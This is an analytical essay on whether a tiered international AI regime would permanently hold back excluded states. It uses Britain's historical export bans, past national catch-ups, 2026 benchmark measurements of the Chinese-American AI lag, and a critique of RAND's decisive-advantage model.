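Britain, the first industrial leader, spent more than a century trying to stop its technology from leaving. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists laws passed between 1695 and 1799 to keep machines and skilled workers at home. A notice in The Gazette, the government's journal, set out the penalties. Anyone who recruited a skilled worker for a foreign country faced a £500 fine and a year in prison, and double that for a second offence. A craftsman who ignored an official warning to come home forfeited his property in Britain and could not inherit. Later laws covered machines for the cotton, iron and steel industries, along with parts, models and plans.

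People found many ways around these laws. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, settled in what is now Belgium and founded a family machine-making business. Jeremy cites an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck to his mother, which describes Boston customs officers asking whether he had sworn a false oath to get his cutlery tools out of England. The officers laughed when Mearbeck answered with a line from a satirical poem, to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it.

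Machines were harder to hide than knowledge, so exporters sent them in pieces. When customs officers seized a piece, often the only person who wanted it was the original owner, who bought it back for a nominal sum and exported it anyway. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a witness told one inquiry that he could export Edinburgh Castle this way.

In 1824 a British parliamentary committee concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop artisans from leaving. According to Hansard, it also found that the ban on emigration was keeping some of them abroad, because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they returned. Parliament repealed the ban that year.

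Britain's ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843, although the government increasingly licensed exceptions. Manchester's machine makers opposed the ban because it made them lose orders. When they petitioned Parliament in 1826, one MP said that artisans were smuggled out when machines were not. He added that Britain had once stopped selling France copper sheathing for ships, and the French had responded by setting up their own factories (Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*).

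In August 1843 William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, argued for repealing the ban on exporting machinery, in a speech recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*. He said foreign manufacturers had paid about 50% more than their British rivals for machines when they depended on smuggling, but paid 20 to 30% more now that Belgium built its own. Freight and import duties would use up most of that difference even if exports were legal, so repeal would save foreign buyers 5 to 10% on a machine. Opponents of repeal had themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced, so repeal would make foreign cloth at most half a percent cheaper. Meanwhile, Belgium's machinery exports had grown from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a boom year.

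The Earl of Stanhope objected that the government's case contradicted itself, because if smuggling had already made the ban meaningless, repeal could hardly bring in many new orders. Stanhope had a point, and Gladstone's own figures suggest that the ban raised foreigners' costs, especially before they had machine makers of their own. The ban probably delayed them, but the wars with France between 1793 and 1815 also kept British technology from the Continent, and it is hard to tell how much of the delay each caused.

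Stanhope also wanted machine makers to report their customers to the authorities. Proposals to track AI chips follow the same idea but are more likely to work, because only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, whereas by the 1840s workshops in several countries could build a loom. Chips also make up far more of the cost of a frontier model than machinery did of the cost of cloth. Paying 30% more for a spinning machine was a nuisance to a Belgian mill owner, but a shortage of chips could stop a follower from training a frontier model.

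### How far coercion explains delay

Japan is the classic case of rapid catch-up. Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024) describes how, in the late 19th century, Japan went from exporting mostly raw products to specialising in manufactures in less than 15 years. It did this even though treaties forced on it in the 1850s and 1860s had opened its ports and held down its tariffs, so it could not use high tariffs to protect new industries.

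In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) tested whether countries needed technical knowledge written in their own language to absorb the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. This knowledge was not secret, but most of the world could not read it. Only places that had it in their own language shifted towards the industries that could use it. Japan did so only after its government had organised a vast effort to put technical knowledge into Japanese. Juhász and colleagues offer the need for such an effort as a reason why no other non-Western country industrialised successfully in that period.

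Japan took much longer to catch up in income, and it has since fallen back. Its income per person, adjusted for prices, was 86% of the American level at the start of the 1990s and is now 63%, according to interest.co.nz (2026).

South Korea caught up with help from the countries that were ahead. It was among the world's poorest countries when the Korean War ended in 1953, but as an American ally it could sell to the American market. Its government steered cheap credit to firms that met export targets. Japanese companies helped build its first large steelworks. Samsung licensed a memory-chip design from the American firm Micron in 1983, and about ten years later it was the world's largest memory-chip maker.

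China took far longer than Japan. It faced similar treaty limits on its tariffs, but it also suffered repeated invasions and a civil war that killed tens of millions, and its government had much less money to spend per person. China was independent of foreign control after 1949, but it began to catch up rapidly only after 1978, when its leaders changed their economic policies and foreign companies started to bring in capital and know-how. Its relations with the United States changed at almost the same time, so it is difficult to say whether they or the new policies mattered more.

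The leader's coercion went furthest in colonial India, where Britain controlled tariffs and used them in the interest of British mills. From 1896 the colonial government taxed Indian mill-made cloth at 3.5% to offset the protection that an equal duty on British cloth would have given. India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 2% in 1900, according to the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates, though much of that fall reflects growth elsewhere.

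But Britain allowed the machines themselves into India, and Bombay had cotton mills with British equipment from the 1850s. Gregory Clark calculated in 1987 that around 1910 one textile worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan, often with similar machines. Japan had a government free to build schools, translate manuals and back new industries for its own purposes, which India did not. Nearly all Japanese children were in primary school by the early 1900s, whereas fewer than one in five Indians could read in the 1951 census.

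Coercion therefore explains part of the delay, and probably a large part in India. It was not necessary for delay, since Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence and still did not industrialise before the First World War. Nor was it always sufficient, since Japan industrialised despite it. Coercion did the most damage where it took away a follower's power to set its own policy. A tiered regime would be much milder than colonial rule, but it would also take away a follower's power to make one decision, about the technology on which catching up might depend.

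### Whether a follower needs the frontier at all

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding would expect exclusion from the frontier to matter less than this suggests. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain economic power more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them or dominating a prominent new industry. Before 1914 Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools across its industries, overtook Britain as the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely and kept its economic lead.

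If this is right, an excluded state could do well by using permitted AI systems better than the leaders use theirs. This is plausible for countries such as Germany or South Korea, which have plenty of engineers and capable firms. This strategy offers less to poor countries, which Comin and Mestieri found were falling behind in how intensively they used new technologies. The countries Ding studied were also free to adopt the best technology of their day. A treaty could cap what an excluded state may adopt, and if the leaders' systems improved quickly above the cap, thorough use of the permitted ones might not make up the difference.

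Followers seem to have more trouble catching up in weapons. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate. Germany launched its first rival to Britain's revolutionary battleship HMS *Dreadnought* within about two years. China had far better access to foreign information, including through cyber-espionage, but had great trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter. Gilli and Gilli argued that modern weapons combine so many interacting parts that a small error in one can ruin the whole weapon. Spies can't steal much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors, because it is in the experience of large teams rather than in files. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that it was as good.

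AI resembles both the battleship and the fighter in some ways. A thief who copies a trained model gets a working product, while one who steals jet-engine drawings still has to work out how to build the engine. The skills and chip-making machinery needed to build the next model are much harder to imitate.

### What a tiered regime would take away

Britain's export ban left Belgium free to build machines for itself and sell them to others. Gladstone told the Commons that an Italian buyer who wanted English machinery had ordered from Belgium instead because of the ban. A tiered AI regime could stop followers from either building or buying, because excluded states would promise not to build frontier systems and the leaders would promise one another not to supply them. Britain had tried to restrict what followers could build in its American colonies, where the Iron Act of 1750 barred new steel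 furnaces and certain kinds of ironworks. The colonists widely ignored the act, and they left the empire within a generation.

Other conditions that helped earlier followers catch up would survive under a treaty, but in weaker form. Researchers could still emigrate, unless the leaders restricted that too, but an excluded state could not legally employ them on frontier systems. It could still translate technical manuals, as Japan did, if the leaders kept publishing them. Companies in the leading countries would still want foreign customers, as Manchester's machine makers did. Those machine makers had to persuade only one parliament to lift Britain's ban on machinery exports in 1843, whereas several governments would have to agree before any of them could relax a treaty.

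Limited capacity to absorb existing technology held back most followers in the past, and restricting frontier AI would not necessarily reduce that capacity. Excluded states could still build schools and power stations, and widespread use of permitted AI might even make up for a shortage of trained people. But some skills come only from doing the work. Samsung's engineers, for example, learned to design memory chips by making them. A country allowed to use AI systems but not to develop advanced ones would lose much of this kind of practice.

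The speed of past catch-ups matters as much as the fact that they happened. Japan took about a century after its revolution of 1868 to approach Western incomes, and South Korea took roughly half a century from the 1960s. India has governed itself since 1947 and is still far behind. The industrial lead was reversible, but for most followers it lasted longer than a lifetime, even though no treaty barred them from building steam engines.

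## How far behind followers are now

By most measurements made in 2026, the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by three to eight months. That looks very small next to the 42 years countries took on average to adopt the technologies Comin and Mestieri studied. But it is a lead over only one country, and China has been drawing on several sources of American technology that a tiered regime would cut off. A few months of AI progress are also worth more than they used to be.

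### Measuring the lag

Evaluators measure a follower's lag in months by giving the leaders' and followers' models the same tests, called benchmarks, and combining each model's results into one score. The lag is the time since a leader's model first reached the follower's current score.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with an index built from many benchmarks. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two groups overlap, but the averages cover different periods. Both averages predate Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026.

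Raschka (2026) updated the comparison to 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

The model was the same on both dates. A follower's lag grows by a day each day until it releases something better, so figures from release day show the lag at its smallest. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), and counting from then would cut the lag to 52 days.

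Labs also hold models back, and Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier with private models. An American lab that kept its best model in-house for six months would add six months to its real lead without changing its published lead.

### Why the measurements disagree

In April 2026, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two or eight months behind the leading American models, depending on the tests. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched American models that were about two months old. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), it matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

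CAISI borrowed its method from exam design. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. After rescaling, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. So if DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

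On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100%, but scores this close to the maximum can't show much of a gap. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can pick the public benchmarks that suit them, and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI works for the government of the leading country, but it chose its benchmarks in advance, so its estimate is probably the better one.

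Stanford University's AI Index reports a gap that looks much smaller, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That figure comes from a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce chess-style ratings. At ratings around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage itself means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same gap would be about 8%. Votes on everyday questions are also a poor measure of performance on hard tasks, where the leaders' advantage seems to be largest.

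Gaps measured in index points are also hard to interpret. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to three. By early December, EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. New American releases may explain the difference, or the index may have changed, since Artificial Analysis replaces some of its tests between versions.

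Keeping the tests fixed would not solve the problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set misleads when used for all past models.

### A wider gap in cyber operations

The gap also depends on the skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched American models four months older on short tasks that test particular skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, which needs a long chain of correct steps, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on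 cyber* found the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills.

A general score can hide large gaps in specific skills. Kimi K3 was about three months behind overall, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at building attacks on software. In tests on 41 flaws in the code that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

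Still, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The first model to do so, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded in April. Measured by first success, China was about three months behind, though the best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. A government planning a cyberattack would care about the success rate, but a single success might be enough to worry a defender.

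American models have since improved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models broke into a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute did not test any Chinese model on this network, so the current gap at this level is unknown.

### How a constant lag can become a larger gap

A seven-month lag is a larger gap in ability in 2026 than it was in 2024, because the leaders now make more progress in that time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR estimated the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

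METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimated that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon of a public model had reached 27 hours.

If a follower is L months behind and the horizon doubles every T months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/T) times the follower's. A seven-month lag means a factor of 2 if the doubling time is seven months, and about 3.8 if it is 3.6 months. With that lag, the follower would have managed 25-minute tasks in 2025, when the leader managed 50-minute ones. Now it would manage tasks of about seven hours, while the leader manages 27-hour ones.

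This is only an illustration, since the lag comes from Epoch's broad index and the doubling time comes from METR's tasks, which are mostly software. The factor also depends on which lag is right, and would be only 1.8 with a three-month lag, which is closer to Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro.

A constant lag is also reassuring because it means that followers have sped up too. If the leader's horizon doubled every 3.6 months while a follower's still doubled every seven, the lag would grow by almost six months a year. None of the measurements shows it growing nearly that fast. Most of the acceleration seems to have spread to followers, as we would expect from Kokotajlo's correction if leaders and followers draw on the same advances. It might stop spreading if leaders speed up their research with AI systems they keep to themselves.

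### How capability reaches followers

Followers can still get much of what the leaders have, and the measured lags reflect that access. A tiered regime would close some of the channels they use, but others would be hard to close.

**Open weights.** A company that publishes its weights gives everyone the finished model. UK AISI points out that the developer cannot then withdraw the model or control who uses it. A treaty could therefore stop new releases but not recall old ones.

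The leading open-weight models come from China. If China were a leader under the treaty, it would presumably have to stop publishing frontier weights, and if it were excluded, it would have to stop building frontier models. Either way, other excluded states would lose their best source of near-frontier models. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was six months behind the frontier in early December, and a treaty might bar its successors too.

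Chinese open-weight models already compete with American models in the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees issued a report on American companies' use of the Chinese models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record, the report found that companies liked the models because they were good, cheap and easy to customise. It called their spread a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

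Chinese models can be much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The Center for a New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) puts Chinese models three to 12 months behind and attributes their spread abroad to low prices and open weights. The House chairs' proposals would limit where Chinese models run in the United States but do little to stop a company in Brazil or Indonesia from using them.

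In distillation, a follower asks a leader's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A leader can make this harder by checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious patterns of use. A tiered regime that cut off excluded states' access to leaders' models would prevent most distillation, but one that gave those states supervised access as compensation would make it possible again.

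People disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own changes in model design. 佘 treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the idea that Chinese labs can only copy, since it appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences. The timing is suggestive at best, because Moonshot could have collected useful outputs before then, and K3.1 Pro is only one model.

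Followers learn from published papers, and leaders learn from followers' papers too. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish many of their techniques. A treaty could require frontier labs to keep their newest methods secret, but methods already published would remain available, and restricting ordinary university research would be much harder to justify.

**Staff movement.** Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. But such moves may matter less to China than they once did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Smaller countries with fewer specialists would probably suffer more than China from limits on migration.

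**Chip purchases.** Chips are the easiest channel for a treaty to restrict because few companies make them. So far, limited supplies have not kept Chinese labs from following closely. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within one point of Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released five months earlier. Epoch's estimates imply that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than a hundredth as much computation as training Grok 4, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

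Imitating a frontier model seems to need far less compute than building the first one. But a lab also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, and the chip shortage may now be having more effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. EconoTimes reported in late November that GLM-5.5, due that month, might slip to 2027. Both are forecasts, but a tiered regime would make roughly the same controls on chips and distillation permanent, so the next few Chinese releases will be a useful test of their effect.

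In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. A treaty would not stop theft, and it would give excluded states more reason to attempt it. Stealing a model could remove a state's lag in a day, but it would not fix a shortage of chips.

A tiered regime would thus work best against new open-weight releases, access to the leaders' models and large purchases of chips. Followers would keep the knowledge that has already spread. China, which has its own engineers and chip industry, could do a good deal with that knowledge, but most countries could not.

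### States that are nowhere near the frontier

Nearly all countries build no frontier models, so months are the wrong measure of how far behind they are. A few countries besides the United States and China have serious developers, such as Mistral in France, but the companies competing for the lead are American and Chinese.

Hardware is similarly concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025, and China 15%. The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. The same year, Oxford researchers led by Zoe Hawkins found that the big cloud companies offered AI chips from data centres in just over 30 countries. Companies elsewhere can rent those chips over the internet, but the country that hosts the chips or the home country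 of the company that owns them can cut off access.

AI use is spread more evenly than AI hardware. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months. These figures count users but don't measure how intensively they use AI. Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries fell behind in how intensively they used earlier technologies.

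The countries that lead in AI development do not necessarily lead in adoption. Microsoft ranked the United Arab Emirates first in AI adoption, at 64%, and the United States 24th, at 28%. This supports Ding's view that a country can adopt a technology widely without leading its development. However, the Emirates' position depends on continued access to models developed mostly elsewhere.

Most of these states would give up little at first by promising not to train frontier models, since they could not train one anyway. Losing access to other countries' models would hurt them much more. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in four bits. Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each could hold it and would cost several hundred thousand dollars. Almost any government could afford that, although serving a whole population would take many more chips. If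 a treaty ended new open-weight releases, a government could keep running K3.1 Pro for as long as its chips lasted, while the leaders' models kept improving.

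## How an early lead could feed on itself

The best followers trail the leaders by months, and so far they have sped up when the leaders did. That could change if being ahead made it easier to get further ahead. The economist Tobias Sytsma built RAND's model to work out when an early AI lead would become a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that feedback widens the lead until the follower cannot restore the balance on any timescale that matters. Sytsma leaves open whether such an advantage would also bring military power.

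The model begins after AGI arrives. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Two blocs, a leader and a follower, compete without allies and do not trade goods with each other.

### The three gaps

The technology gap, x, compares the quality of the two blocs' AI. The deployment gap, z, compares how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap, h, compares the chips, data centres and power they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times as high.

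Three equations describe how the gaps change:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income per person.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How a technology gap affects its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
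| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income lead adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

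If λx is −0.14, for example, and nothing else acts on the technology gap, the gap halves about every five years. The min and max terms account for chip shortages. A country learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so when z exceeds h, the country learns nothing from the extra deployment, and the τ term pulls its deployment back towards what the hardware allows.

When hardware is ample and investment responds quickly to productivity, the income gap is x + z. When investment responds slowly, incomes at first reflect only about 70% of the productivity gap, and the rest follows as the leader builds up capital. With ample hardware, slow investment therefore delays the income gap but cannot stop a growing lead from widening further.

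### When a lead grows instead of fading

Once the head start is over, the feedback coefficients decide whether the lead shrinks.

If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than copying helps the follower catch up, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative. In the deployment loop, wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and better AI finds more uses. The lead grows if

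βρ > λx·λz,

that is, if the two effects together are stronger than the forces closing each gap.

The hardware loop applies when chips are scarce. Higher income buys more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. With fast investment, the lead grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

A worked example of the deployment loop shows how much depends on small differences. Suppose hardware is ample, investment is fast, λx is −0.14 and λz is −0.20, so that λx·λz is 0.028. In the long run the gaps grow or shrink at the rate

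r = ½[λx + λz + √((λx − λz)² + 4βρ)].

If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and r is about −0.017. The lead fades, but takes about 41 years to halve. If both are 0.20, their product is 0.04 and r is about 0.032, so the logarithmic gap doubles in about 21 years.

A government might struggle to tell these two cases apart, though they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the first case, below the threshold, a leader that starts 50% richer than the follower would still be 22% richer after 41 years, so even a shrinking lead could last a lifetime. In the second, above the threshold, the lead would grow, but dominance need not come quickly. The leader would be 2.25 times as rich as the follower after about 21 years, and would need roughly 75 years to become a hundred times as rich.

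A tiered regime could itself move a country across the threshold. If restrictions on copying changed λx from −0.14 to −0.05, then with a β and ρ of 0.15, the follower would no longer catch up, and the logarithmic gap would double about every 16 years.

The hardware loop widens a lead only if spending is high. If λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.20, the β needed for the lead to grow falls as μ rises. At a μ of 0.003, which Sytsma matches to global cloud spending in 2025, β would have to exceed 9, but the simulations allow at most 1. Epoch AI describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of world output. If that means a μ of 0.01, β still has to exceed 2.7. At a μ of 0.1, which Sytsma likens to a wartime mobilisation, β only has to exceed 0.14. On these values, the hardware loop is weak at present, but a leader that devoted a much larger share of its income to AI could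 start it.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges in the table. In 2,024 runs (about 51%), the lead grew into a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. It grew but fell short of that gap in another 28%, and it faded in about 21%.

To become a hundred times richer than the follower in 20 years, the leader would have to outgrow it by about 26 percentage points a year. By comparison, Western incomes in 2000 were 7.2 times those of the rest of the world, after two centuries of divergence. If a leader a hundred times richer put 10% of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware each year.

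The 28% meet RAND's definition of decisive economic advantage because the lead is growing. But after 20 years, the leaders in these cases were on average only about 30% richer than the followers, a smaller gap than those between many countries today.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others and the deployment loop for two. Deployment alone rarely produces a gap that large because a country that keeps expanding its use of AI runs short of chips, and hardware then limits further expansion. Given the range of λx, technology would have been self-reinforcing (λx above zero) in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Nearly four in five of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest.

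According to RAND's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though some runs took only three years. Longer head starts made large gaps more common. With fast investment, a hundredfold gap emerged in 62% of runs with a 24-month head start, compared with 46% of runs with a three-month one. But the share of leads that faded stayed near 20% regardless of the length of the head start.

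### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and hampers its supply chains and construction of data centres. The strong version prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the runs without an explosion, though that figure comes from only about 80 runs. When there was an explosion, it prevented the gap in only 11.5% of runs and delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the rest.

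The 11.5% figure partly reflects how Sytsma defined denial. Even the strong version of denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can make a self-reinforcing technology fade only if λx was barely positive. A blockade or sabotage campaign might lower λx much more, but would risk war.

RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the explosion runs, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early and much less often if it began later. The conclusion fits the other runs poorly, because strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at the fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30% to 93%.

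The closest real example of such a policy is the American restriction on chip sales to China, which a leader imposes on a follower. Excluded states could do the same to the leaders only if they controlled something the leaders cannot get elsewhere. A few do, though countries such as Brazil and Kenya do not. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. If a treaty excluded all three places and they acted together, they could slow the leaders badly. But they would be cutting off their best customers, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for protection.

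Most excluded states could more easily attempt what Sytsma calls ecosystem containment, which means keeping the leader's AI out of their own markets and persuading other countries to do the same. In the model, even the strong version averted a hundredfold gap in only 0.8% of explosion runs and 19.3% of the others. States that tried it would also give up the benefits of using the leader's systems. The more effective policy is available to very few excluded states.

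### How much the assumptions decide

The shares of runs are not probabilities, because most of the divergence follows from the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive, and with the other ranges in the table, any positive value makes the lead grow. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

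The parameter ranges for the deployment loop are similarly tilted. Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence for setting β and ρ, and lets each vary from 0 to 1. At the midpoints, their product is 0.25, more than twice the largest value λx·λz can take when both are negative. In the model, a shortage of hardware is the main restraint on this loop.

Sytsma describes the results as a map of possible dynamics, not a forecast. RAND's summary goes further and presents the many hundredfold gaps as a sign that decisive dynamics don't require exceptional assumptions. But 96% of those gaps depend on AI improving itself faster than its advances can be copied, which has never happened and would be exceptional if it did.

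The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on a doubtful calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. Half of the improvement matters for the economy, and a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

The speed at which the leader would pull away is different from λx, which is the additional speed per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1. A leader with a fixed speed advantage stops pulling away once the follower has automated researchers too, but if λx is positive, the existing gap keeps widening even then.

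A positive λx also does not require the follower's lag in months to increase. The difference in quality can grow exponentially while the follower stays seven months behind, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. If the technology eventually hits a ceiling, the follower reaches it seven months after the leader and the gap closes. An excluded state is in a worse position, because the treaty would stop it from following the path at all.

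The equations also assume that catching up is no easier when the gap is large. This conflicts with Gerschenkron's account, in which backward countries have more to borrow. Sytsma notes that if catch-up strengthened with the gap, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit. For instance, if λx were 0.1 at parity and fell by 0.05 for each unit of x, and technology depended on nothing else, the gap would stop growing at x = 2, where the leader's AI is about 7.4 times as good as the follower's.

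A finite gap can still be permanent. In this example, the follower would stay at about a seventh of the leader's level as long as the coefficients stayed the same. That gap would support the objection to tiers almost as well as a hundredfold gap would.

The RAND report is inconsistent about permanence. It opens by describing the follower's position under a decisive economic advantage as essentially permanent, but Sytsma later says the outcome is not necessarily permanent, since regimes can shift and followers can contest an advantage. The later statement fits the model better. Except in the tests of denial, the model holds all its coefficients constant for 20 years, while in reality wars, new inventions, changes of government and new alliances would alter them. The model supports a durable advantage, which some followers would find too expensive to undo.

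### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Because so much depends on the sign of λx, it is important to find out whether AI already speeds up its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a first set of figures, estimating that the company's model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

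IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how far AI had automated them. Claude either worked with people or led on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely alone. It would have been better for someone other than Claude to do the rating. The 26% figure also measures who does the work, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes.

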